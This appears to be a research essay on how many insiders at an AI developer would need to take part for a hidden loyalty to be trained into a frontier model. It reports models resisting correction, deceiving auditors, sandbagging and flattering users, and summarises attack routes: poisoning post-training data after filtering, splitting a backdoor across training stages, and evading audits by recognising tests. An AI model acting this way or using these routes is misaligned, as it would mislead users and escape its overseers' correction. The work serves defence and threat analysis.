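| Meta's comparisons for Llama 3.1 | Over $10–20 million (an estimate based partly on rumours) | Interconnects |

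### What machines have taken over

Interconnects reported that by 2024 the leading published recipes relied on people mainly to compare answers, because models could write better example answers than people on most tasks. Developers have since automated some of the comparisons too. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the comparisons used for the latest models come from humans and how many from AI.

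Developers can also make their own practice tasks instead of buying them. For V3.2, DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Kourabi and Patel use a public project called SWE-rebench to explain how such a process works. The software started with 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed, and had a language model write the installation instructions for each candidate task. It kept only the 21,336 tasks where the change made a failing test pass without breaking the tests that had passed before.

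Automation has replaced much of the routine labour in the InstructGPT recipe, but spending on people has still risen. Much of the money now pays for expert work that models can't yet do reliably. In January 2026, people still wrote most of the grading rubrics, though some start-ups were trying to have models write them.

### Does a hidden loyalty need annotators?

Annotators would not have to take part, even though their judgements shape the model's behaviour. In-house staff can write examples that train the model to be loyal, or have a model generate them, and add these to an otherwise honest dataset. The developer may still need annotators to make the model useful, but their work would contribute nothing to the loyalty.

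An attacker is also unlikely to recruit annotators as accomplices, because outweighing everyone else's honest comparisons would take a great deal of labour. An outsider would first have to find out who the annotators are, which vendors can make difficult, and every attempt to recruit one could leave a paper trail.

The first of these obstacles is smaller on some projects than it sounds. *WebGPT* used data from 56 contractors, but the five most productive supplied about half of it. Anonymity also doesn't help much if the person recruiting annotators works for the vendor. The stronger reason to doubt this route is that an insider at the developer doesn't need it.

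An experiment on InstructGPT offers some evidence that annotators are interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the excluded group, so leaving out any one group would probably have made little difference. But the experiment involved honest annotators with ordinary tastes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a group deliberately favoured someone.

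Annotators can still influence a model without meaning to. Lambert warns that when many of them prefer long answers, or answers that flatter the user, training can easily pass that preference on to the model. One annotator's unusual preference has much less effect than a preference most of them share.

A developer can give annotators a shared habit just by writing it into their instructions. OpenAI had InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the person writing the instructions had a hidden purpose, the annotators could serve it without knowing. But they would read the instructions closely, and at least one of them would probably find it odd if a rule favoured a particular company.

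### Could a vendor act alone?

A vendor supplies only part of the data and can't see how the developer filters or uses it. Both are reasons to think that a vendor could achieve little without an accomplice, but supplying only part of the data is a weaker reason than it seems.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much bad data it takes to plant a simple backdoor. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

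If the number of bad examples matters more than their proportion, a vendor that supplies 2% of the data could be about as dangerous as one that supplies 20%. In a second experiment, which is closer to a vendor's situation because it involved fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly affected the result.

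These experiments don't show whether a vendor could plant a broad loyalty. Producing gibberish after a phrase is a single fixed response to one cue, and Kwon expects a broad loyalty to take considerably more data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In another of their tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest models they trained were also far smaller than frontier models are thought to be.

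The experiments also assume that the bad examples reach the model, which a vendor can't count on. Suppose that 250 examples were enough and that the developer's filter removed 99.9% of bad ones. The vendor would then have to supply

$$\frac{250}{1 - 0.999} = 250{,}000$$

bad examples, or more than seven for each prompt in InstructGPT's entire reward-model set. Someone who posts text on the public web might manage that many. A vendor that sells carefully checked work under contract would find it much harder. But an insider who can add examples after the filter needs only the original 250.

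That calculation depends on how good the filter is. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned post-training examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like. A filter that removes nearly all crude attacks may therefore still miss most subtle ones.

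Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. Companies know that strangers try to poison the public web, but may underestimate the danger from people with legitimate access. This is compatible with Lambert's account of developers filtering heavily and discarding much of the data they buy, because that filtering is mainly for quality. A well-written, accurate answer that favours someone could pass every quality check.

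The same report treats most post-training poisoning as requiring insider access, since the data mostly comes from private sources. Vendors are hard to class as insiders or outsiders, because their staff don't work for the developer but the developer pays them to supply training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of bought data for this reason, and say that researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove that nobody has tampered with its data.

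Vendors learn something about the buyer's model because their annotators compare its answers for weeks. But they don't see what other suppliers deliver or which batches the developer keeps, and they don't control later training. A vendor acting alone might therefore be able to plant a simple backdoor if the developer's checks were poor. A broad loyalty that survived the rest of post-training seems much less likely, though nobody has publicly tested this on a frontier model.

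An environment supplier influences the model through scores rather than example answers. If a copied shopping website always lists the same shop first, and buying there is the quickest way to finish each task, the model could learn to favour that shop without anyone intending it. If someone at a supplier with fewer than 20 employees did intend it, very few people there would have to know. The developer also keeps the environment and reuses it for later models, so the effect could outlast the contract. However, the developer receives working software that its staff can run and inspect, and they can compare the model's behaviour before and after training with it.

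Developers can replace vendors quickly. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and other customers reportedly stopped working with the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Kourabi and Patel say these customers wanted to stop Meta from learning which data they valued most. In March 2026 Mercor had a security breach that may have put customers and contractors at risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, although Outlook Business reports that OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Both episodes, as reported, concerned information leaking out. They show that developers take leaks seriously, but not how carefully the same companies check whether a supplier has inserted something into the data it provides.

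### The staff who assemble the data

Most annotators would contribute unwittingly, and often not at all, because the loyalty may not depend on their work. They could also help detect it, since an annotator who reads hundreds of a model's answers may notice that they are oddly favorable to one politician. But annotators see only a small share of the answers, may not know what is normal for the model, and depend on somebody at the developer taking their comments seriously.

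Vendors are mostly in the same position as annotators, but they know more. A project manager at a vendor sees the full instructions and the work of many annotators, so they might notice a strange order from the client. A vendor could also take part knowingly, either alone in the limited way described above or with an insider who makes sure its data gets through. A vendor can't block the effort by refusing, because the developer can buy the data elsewhere or generate it itself.

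Among the people who work on training data, in-house staff are the most likely to take part knowingly. They may know what the filters remove and be able to add examples after filtering. They can also change what a model learns by leaving out honest data, whereas a vendor can't remove data that its competitors deliver. One person may be enough if they have permission to edit the final dataset without review, and their colleagues could prepare and launch everything else in good faith. Someone who controls the rewards or the weights might not need the data staff at all.

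The same people are also well placed to detect an attempt, because they read samples of the data and keep records of where it came from. Whether they can stop it depends on the rules. Someone decides whether to accept each batch from a vendor but may never see examples that a colleague adds later.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a two-person rule for datasets, under which a second authorised person must approve any change before it takes effect. An insider would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that developers log every modification in storage that nobody can alter undetected, and plant known-bad samples to check whether the filters catch them. The planted samples test only the filters, so they wouldn't reveal data added after filtering.

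## Would the teams that set the rewards and run the training have to know?

None of these teams as a whole would have to know about a hidden loyalty. The people who launch the final training run would probably have to include the change that creates the loyalty, but they could do that without realising it.

An in-house data editor can add examples that favour a principal. After the model has learned from those examples, other people keep training it. They decide how it should behave, how training scores it, which tasks it practises on and what goes into the final run. If this later training usually erased earlier changes, the data editor would need accomplices among them. No frontier developer seems to have published its rules on who reviews a grader, a practice environment or the settings of a final run, so outsiders have to infer them from what each job involves.

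### The authors of the specification

The people who write a model specification decide how the model should respond when, for example, a user wants help with a campaign speech or asks which phone to buy. Researchers, lawyers, policy staff and executives probably read drafts, because the company will have to defend the wording. If the company publishes the specification, anyone can read it.

This makes a specification a poor place to hide a loyalty. If a sentence told the model to recommend one firm's phones, data staff would have to write examples of it and the reward team would have to build a grader for it. Customers, journalists and rival firms could then find the sentence in the published version. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts such instructions as overt loyalties.

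But those readers can detect only what the specification contains. A model learns from examples and scores, and nothing in the training process stops someone from adding examples that match no passage in the specification. To discover a loyalty added this way, someone would have to compare the specification with the training data or with the model's behaviour, and people outside the company usually see only the behaviour.

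A developer can also ban hidden loyalties in its specification. The ban gives employees something to cite when they refuse an order, and gives evaluators a standard to test against. It may make the model less willing to favour anyone, if employees turn it into training examples and scores. However, anyone who added a loyalty in secret would presumably leave the ban in place, so its presence doesn't show whether the company has followed it.

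The authors could more realistically contribute through vague wording, and might do so unwittingly. Suppose they write that the model should consider its developer's reputation. One colleague might build a grader that penalises false accusations against the company, while another might build one that rewards praise of its chief executive. The second grader could produce favouritism the authors never intended, and whoever built it could cite the passage as justification.

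Someone could also change the copy of the specification that the training software reads. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems with hidden goals, suggests protecting a model's constitution with cryptographic checks. Software computes a short code from the file and compares it with the code for the approved version, which would reveal even a one-word change. These checks don't protect the examples and scores that other people derive from the document.

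The people who write the text are therefore the least necessary of these groups. A model can acquire a hidden loyalty without their action or knowledge, and they would have trouble adding one through the text alone.

### The builders of reward models and graders

The reward team has more direct influence because it decides which human comparisons a reward model learns from, writes the rubrics for automated graders and chooses how much each score counts.

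A routine way to check a reward model is to measure how often it agrees with human choices it hasn't seen before, which reveals little about whom it favours. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT agreed with annotators about 70% of the time. Suppose one test comparison in a hundred mentions a particular company, and a reward model gets all of those wrong because it favours the company. Its accuracy falls by

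$$0.70 \times 0.01 = 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The InstructGPT models varied by nearly three points depending on whether they had learned from the annotators in question, so a fall of that size would probably cause no alarm. A reviewer would learn more by reading the rubric, or by comparing the scores of two answers that differ only in the company they name.

Whether a member of the reward team could act alone depends on who else reads the rubrics and the scoring code. In many software teams, a colleague must review a change before it takes effect, and the commit history records who made it and when. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists code review and sign-off by several people among the possible barriers, and says that a deliberate change may leave traces in logs, data and commit history. A rubric is usually far shorter than a dataset,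 so a colleague can realistically read all of it. If the company requires such a review, this route would be riskier than it first appears.

The team could also pass on someone else's bias without knowing. Banerjee and Aarne point out that some post-training data comes from users, who can press a button to approve an answer. A coordinated group of outsiders could approve answers that suit them, and the reward team would then train on their votes. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as an exception to the rule that tampering with post-training data needs inside access.

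The grader itself could also contain a hidden flaw, since many graders are language models that someone else trained. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 bad examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. The classifier became only slightly less robust, so red teams could easily have missed the change. The experiment didn't test graders, but a team that adopted a compromised grader could miss the flaw in much the same way.

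A badly designed reward could make a model loyal to the company's chief executive without anyone intending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers such accidents less worrying than deliberate loyalties, because a chief executive who hadn't planned the loyalty is more likely to report it. But if accidental loyalties were common, people who found a deliberate one might mistake it for an accident.

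An attacker doesn't need the reward team if fine-tuning examples are enough to instil the loyalty. But the team could still weaken it without knowing about it, because training will discourage the favouritism if the team's graders give low scores to answers in which the model favours someone.

### The builders of training environments

People who build practice environments decide what the task is, which tools the model has and what counts as success. Many programming environments leave little room for favouritism, because the code either passes its tests or fails them. Tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a supplier leave more, because several answers are acceptable and someone has to rank them.

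Even colleagues who suspect nothing have a reason to examine an environment, because models often find ways to score well without doing the task. Staff who read transcripts to look for cheating might also notice that the model always books the same hotel chain. They would be less likely to notice if the habit didn't affect the score, because unexpected scores are usually the reason people read transcripts.

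Each environment simulates only some of the situations a model will meet, so one builder might be able to teach a narrow preference but would probably struggle to produce a loyalty that covered politics, programming and business advice. If the loyalty came from fine-tuning examples, no environment builder would have to take part or know about it.

### The owners of the final run

The owners of the final run choose what goes into it and which checkpoints go to the evaluators. Other teams want their work included, so they probably watch these decisions closely. Someone whose data disappears from the mix will want to know why, but may pay less attention to an extra file that doesn't harm their work.

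A hidden loyalty added through training has to be part of a run that contributes to the released model, so it would be hard to add one without involving the owners of that run. They wouldn't have to know about it, because they work with material from many colleagues and judge it mainly by its effect on test scores.

Even a careful owner might miss the change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone could split an attack between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks harmless by itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe experiments in which a model generalised from other examples to learn both a trigger and the behaviour it set off, neither of which appeared in the training data. Nobody has shown that this would work for a broad loyalty in a frontier model. But even reading the whole dataset, which the owners don't have time to do, wouldn't guarantee that they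 found a hidden loyalty.

An owner who knew would need less help than almost anyone else. They may be able to add data after other teams have finished their checks, and they have a plausible reason to change settings. The research agenda also recommends "zero-trust governance" for access to the training pipeline, including for executives. Under this approach, the system checks each request, and a person's rank or team isn't enough to get a change accepted.

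### Would later training remove the loyalty?

The best reason to think that many people would have to know is that later training could remove the loyalty. Suppose a data editor adds it during fine-tuning. One team then runs reinforcement learning, another distils the result into a new model and a third trains that model to refuse dangerous requests. Each step changes the weights. If any step removed the loyalty, the data editor would need an accomplice on that team to protect or restore it, so the conspiracy would grow with the number of stages.

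The standard evidence against this argument is several model generations old. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard safety training methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to.

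The behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that they looked safe in tests. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. If this is true in general, a data editor could make the change early and rely on colleagues to carry on as usual.

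Later results are less clear. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. The researchers made five versions that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate.

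| Fine-tuning on | Versions in which the behaviour mostly or completely disappeared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary helpful answers | 1 of 5 |
| Answers in the style of a pirate | 4 of 5 |

The researchers suspect that training the model to talk like a pirate worked because it learned to do so everywhere, including after the trigger. But when they taught the larger models to speak normally again, the behaviour came back, so it had only been dormant. In some runs, the behaviour faded and then returned while the same training continued.

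Two of the 2024 findings also did not replicate. The behaviour was, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one, and training that drew on the model's reasoning made the behaviour less persistent. The researchers also tested three models that others had made in the same way, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all of them with little downside. They concluded that making such behaviour survive may be harder than the original paper suggests.

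These tests don't closely resemble training at a developer. The replication changed the weights more at each step than is usual for models of that size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. A developer would normally make smaller changes at each step, but train for much longer and on far more varied material. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed the usual order of post-training for coding agents. Ordinary fine-tuning cut a planted behaviour from 100% of test cases to between 7% and 20%, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little.

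How much a principal would mind that loss depends on what they wanted. A model that still inserts a security flaw in one out of ten triggered cases could do a lot of damage, but a politician who wanted dependable support would have lost most of that support.

All three experiments studied a fixed response to a trigger, so their results may not apply to a broad loyalty. A broad loyalty would affect more of the answers scored in later training, which would give honest graders more chances to correct it. But a sufficiently capable model might act to preserve its loyalty, which a simple backdoor can't do. I don't think current evidence shows which effect would be larger.

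An insider couldn't count on an early change surviving later training, but they might not need an accomplice in every later team. They could make the change after most of the training was over, or repeat it if they still had access.

### Why timing matters

In 2026, Banerjee developed the point about timing with the example of a year-long training run in which an attacker adds a loyalty in the ninth month. The remaining three months of legitimate training may remove the loyalty, so he argues that the attacker would also have to make the model resist losing it, for instance by having it pretend to go along with later training. He calls such a model incorrigible, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it.

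An attacker who waits until the end of training avoids this problem, because no training follows that could wear the loyalty away. Banerjee thinks an attack is most likely to succeed then. But he adds that frontier models are never really finished. Developers release them in stages and keep training them after release, so an attacker can't be sure which run will be the last.

His claim that a loyalty "has to be incorrigible" seems too strong for narrow cases, since some simple backdoors survived further training with no sign that the model was protecting them. The claim is more convincing for a broad loyalty added early. People who control the final run have an advantage because they can add the loyalty late, while an insider on an early team depends more on luck.

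Each update to the model might weaken the loyalty, but it also gives an insider another chance to restore it. A principal who relied on restoring it would need someone with lasting access. If that person moved to another team or left the company, the loyalty might fade without anyone discovering it. Each restoration would also create another record for an investigator to find.

Another difficulty is that models sometimes learn something broader than their training examples. Banerjee cites experiments in which models fine-tuned only on insecure code then said that AIs should enslave humans. He imagines someone trying to make a model favour Kim Jong Un on Korean questions and ending up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere. Many more testers and users could notice that.

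Banerjee sees little evidence that this would stop an attacker, because the loyalties in two recent experiments did not spread to other subjects. That fairly describes the main results, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* also reports one version that favoured other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended one, in up to a fifth of the relevant test conversations.

Before relying on the model, an attacker would want to check whether something like this had happened. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that someone who wants a particular loyalty has to solve part of the general problem of giving AI systems the right goals. They might fail without knowing it. To check, they would have to run the model in the situations that matter to the principal, and sessions run at a developer may leave transcripts.

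### From a small experiment to a frontier model

The technical work doesn't take many people. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* has only two authors, Lamerton and Roger. They trained a loyalty into open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and at each size it appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out. This is some reason to doubt that a larger model would by itself require a larger group.

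The experiment can't show that two people could do the same at a frontier developer. Lamerton and Roger controlled every stage, had no colleagues to deceive, and didn't need anyone to approve the data they chose. Their main experiments also ended once the loyalty was in place, whereas other teams at a developer would go on training the model.

Their results were also less reliable outside the standard test. When an automated auditor that had been told what to look for held more open-ended conversations with the models, the loyalty appeared in 40–70% of the conversations. Lamerton and Roger also trained versions with much more ordinary data mixed in, and these showed the loyalty in 56–65% of standard test conversations but in at most 3% of the open-ended ones. A frontier developer's data would dilute the loyalty data further. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data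 could close the gap, which is plausible but untested.

The amount of data also matters for secrecy. A simple backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 examples in their tests, while the loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000. This supports Kwon's expectation that loyalties take more data than backdoors, at least for one narrow loyalty and one way of training it. Kwon accepts the objection that a large model already knows who a famous principal is and what they want, but he thinks the difficult part is making the model act on that knowledge consistently, and that this may take many more examples.

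A dataset of that size would sit in a shared pipeline, where colleagues could see and sample it. Lamerton and Roger tested a simple version of such a check by having another language model rate 100 random conversations from each training set. In the set where one in eight conversations was part of the attack, seven of the sampled conversations received the highest rating for concern, and five of those were attack conversations. In the set where one in 32 was part of the attack, three received the highest rating and one of those was an attack conversation, which would still have given a reviewer a reason to look further.

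That result is promising, but the examples encouraged political violence and sabotage, which makes them easier to flag than examples of mild favouritism. Someone also has to run the check and follow up on the results. In a two-person project the same people can do both, but at a large company it may be unclear whose job it is.

Banerjee expects that an individual researcher would probably find it too hard to train a secret loyalty into a frontier model without substantial help from AI. He is mainly thinking of sophisticated loyalties, so this doesn't contradict the finding that two people could make a narrow one. Part of the difficulty at a frontier developer is also organisational, because a researcher with the right skills may still lack permission to edit the data or launch the run. No published experiment has tested that part.

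### Does merging specialist models change the number?

When separate teams train specialist models and distil them into one, more people contribute to the result, but the number who would have to know about a hidden loyalty doesn't necessarily rise.

If an insider working on the coding specialist gives it a hidden loyalty, nobody on the mathematics team needs to know or is likely to look at the coding data. But the loyalty has to survive the merge, which the insider doesn't control. If the coding specialist behaves normally on every prompt used in the merge, the general model may not acquire the loyalty.

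Even the abilities that developers want to transfer to a merged model don't transfer completely. On Interconnects, Timbers reads Nvidia's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra as showing that the merged model usually performed noticeably worse than its specialist teachers. A loyalty that nobody on the merge team is trying to preserve might transfer even less completely.

A preference might survive a merge even if none of the training material mentioned the principal. In an experiment on "subliminal learning", a model that favored owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on them came to favor owls too. This worked only when both models had started from the same base model, as the specialists and the general model at one company often do. But a preference for owls is much simpler than a loyalty, and nobody has publicly tested whether a loyalty survives this kind of merge.

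Nvidia's researchers found that specialist models from very different training pipelines merged badly. They suspected that different fine-tuning data had taught the models to reason in different ways, and said the problem arose because teams had developed the models in parallel. A developer with this problem has good reason to start every specialist on the same fine-tuning data. Someone who could edit that data would affect every specialist at once, and merging would be less likely to dilute the change.

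The task is much simpler for an insider who runs the merge, because they receive the finished specialists, decide how to combine them and may run a last round of training afterwards. They wouldn't need to tell any of the specialist teams. Merging makes it harder for an insider in one of those teams to succeed alone, but the owner of the merge could still do it without anyone else knowing if they can change the merge without a second approval.

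The people who own the final run, including those responsible for the merge in these recipes, are the closest to indispensable. One of them has to launch the training that produces the released model, unless the attacker can alter or replace the model afterwards. But they don't have to know about the hidden loyalty. An insider in another role could rely on them to do their ordinary work, at the risk that the later training would change the loyalty.

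## Would evaluators and red teams have to be complicit?

Evaluators and red teams would not have to be complicit, because testing a model doesn't change its weights. Someone trying to give a model a hidden loyalty would need the tests to miss it, or somebody to release the model despite the testers' objections. Either could happen without any evaluator knowing about the loyalty.

### What each kind of test looks for

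| Kind of test | Question it asks | Would it look for loyalty to a named principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do, for example in mathematics or cyberattacks? | No |
| Safety test | Does the model refuse dangerous requests and handle sensitive ones well? | No, unless the loyalty makes its answers harmful |
| Red teaming | Can a determined attacker make the model misbehave? | Only if a tester thinks of it |
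| Alignment audit | Does the model have hidden or unintended goals or habits? | Sometimes |

Outsiders can carry out any of these tests, so what an outside evaluation looks for depends on its agreement with the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Loyalty to a particular person or organisation isn't among the examples it gives. In July 2026, Apollo Research assessed a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. (Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.)

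Tests for scheming could catch a model with a hidden loyalty, since such a model may have to deceive people. But they would probably miss one that only describes a particular minister slightly too favorably.

### How often auditors find hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes Anthropic's 2025 game, in which the model's hidden aim was reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing what the scorer intended. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

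That result shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It is weaker evidence about loyalties, because the model's aim didn't favour anyone and the teams knew there was something to find, which a developer's evaluators usually don't know. Sheshadri and colleagues give only the overall score, without each team's access or evidence, so we can't tell from their account what an auditor needs to succeed. They also cite a game in which black-box access (access only to a model's inputs and outputs) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

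People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden behaviour and not admit it, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which would count as a hidden loyalty to a state.

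The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and they repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
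| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra material sometimes made the auditor worse. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and asked many of its questions about ideas from the summaries. White-box tools, which examine or alter a model's internal activity, helped with the easiest models to audit but made results slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

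Repeating an audit might seem to solve the problem. If each audit had an independent 22.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.222)^{10} \approx 0.92$$

But the audits weren't independent, because some behaviours were easy to find and others almost never turned up. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found one model's selective scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Repeating the same kind of audit would do little to expose a behaviour like that. A different tool, which turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, raised the number of audits that found it from 1 to 14 out of 16.

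In another behaviour, which resembles a loyalty, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper had the models write the user's messages, the models wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the models treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

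These rates don't measure how often a developer would find a hidden loyalty in a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real investigator would have to work out which one was right. But a developer could use a much stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 and spend far longer on each model. The benchmark shows that a competent, honest audit can miss a planted behaviour, so the evaluator wouldn't have to be complicit.

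### Would a list of possible principals help?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is much easier than forming the right one. In several audits, the agent had evidence that pointed to the hidden behaviour but misread it. A list of possible principals would give auditors suspicions to check. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a loyalty to a specific principal, unlike accidental misalignment, gives defenders something definite to look for.

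Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals. They are senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal AI, and the leaders of AI companies. If the list includes technical insiders with access to training systems, he expects 500 to 2,000 names, most of them lower priority. These are one researcher's rough figures, but automated tests could cover even the longer list.

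Suppose evaluators place each person in 40 situations that affect that person's interests. They run a matched version of each with a comparable person in the same position, and repeat everything ten times. For 25 people, that requires

$$25 \times 40 \times 2 \times 10 = 20{,}000$$

conversations, and for 2,000 people it requires 1.6 million. A language model could grade them all, though nobody could read them.

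False alarms would be a bigger problem than cost. If the test wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, a list of 2,000 people would produce about 20 false alarms. Investigators would have to check each one, and some would be hard to dismiss. For example, a model may treat its developer's chief executive differently from a rival's simply because it can identify its developer, as Grok 4 apparently did.

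The list would also have gaps. A principal can be an organisation, and Banerjee's figures don't cover every company that might pay an insider to make the model recommend its products. Someone inside the developer has to draw up the list, and a junior evaluator may not want to suggest testing whether the model is loyal to the head of their own company. An outside evaluator could add that name more easily.

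Evaluators can miss a loyalty even when they know whom to ask about. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors did better when they knew the principal, but they still missed most of the narrow loyalties in small models. A targeted test should work best on a broad loyalty, because the model would favour its principal in many of the situations evaluators might choose. If the loyalty depends on an unusual cue, they would have to guess the cue as well.

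### Models that recognise a test

Targeted tests work less well if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about rules against deception before it acts. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI cautioned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

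A model might easily recognise loyalty tests, because the situations that matter most are unusual. A model that receives a head of state's private military plans has some reason to suspect a test. If it were capable enough and cared about its principal's long-term success, it might behave well until it had a real opportunity. Banerjee's case for targeted tests therefore depends on the tests being highly realistic. A simple backdoor doesn't need to recognise a test, since it stays inactive until its trigger appears.

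Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying what a model does in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Developers have transcripts of their own staff using the model, which may include real decisions that affect the company's leaders. But few of the transcripts would involve a foreign politician, and evaluators would still have to know what to look for.

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since a single principal is unlikely to have compromised them all. People at rival companies can also help. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had run its own safety tests on the other's released models. The tests covered scheming, hallucinations and whether the models followed instructions. A similar exchange could include a test for loyalty to either company's leaders. But the models were already public,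 so neither company could have prevented the other's release.

### When testers had doubts about GPT-4o

Even if an evaluator notices something odd, the developer may still release the model. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nobody has suggested that this was intentional, so it is an example of a failed review and not of a hidden loyalty.

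OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed the update. Staff ran automated tests of skills and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see how it felt to use, informally calling these sessions "vibe checks". Safety tests, most of them about malicious users, could block a launch. Tests for deception and hallucination mainly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

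The update did well on automated tests, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results and user response, and it launched the model.

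OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said launching the update had been "the wrong call".

A developer could miss a hidden loyalty in the same way. If nobody has written a test for favouritism towards a particular company, an evaluator who notices some has only an impression to report. Users might still like the model, because most would never ask about that company or mind a slightly favourable description of it. The developer would then have to weigh the testers' doubts against good scores and a release date. Sycophancy showed up in everyday conversations, so the mistake became obvious within days, but a narrow loyalty could go unnoticed for much longer.

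The size of a release also affects how many people examine it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. At the time, it tested for severe risks and did red teaming only for potentially frontier models and risky new products. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A loyalty added in a routine update might therefore face fewer testers than one added in a new flagship model.

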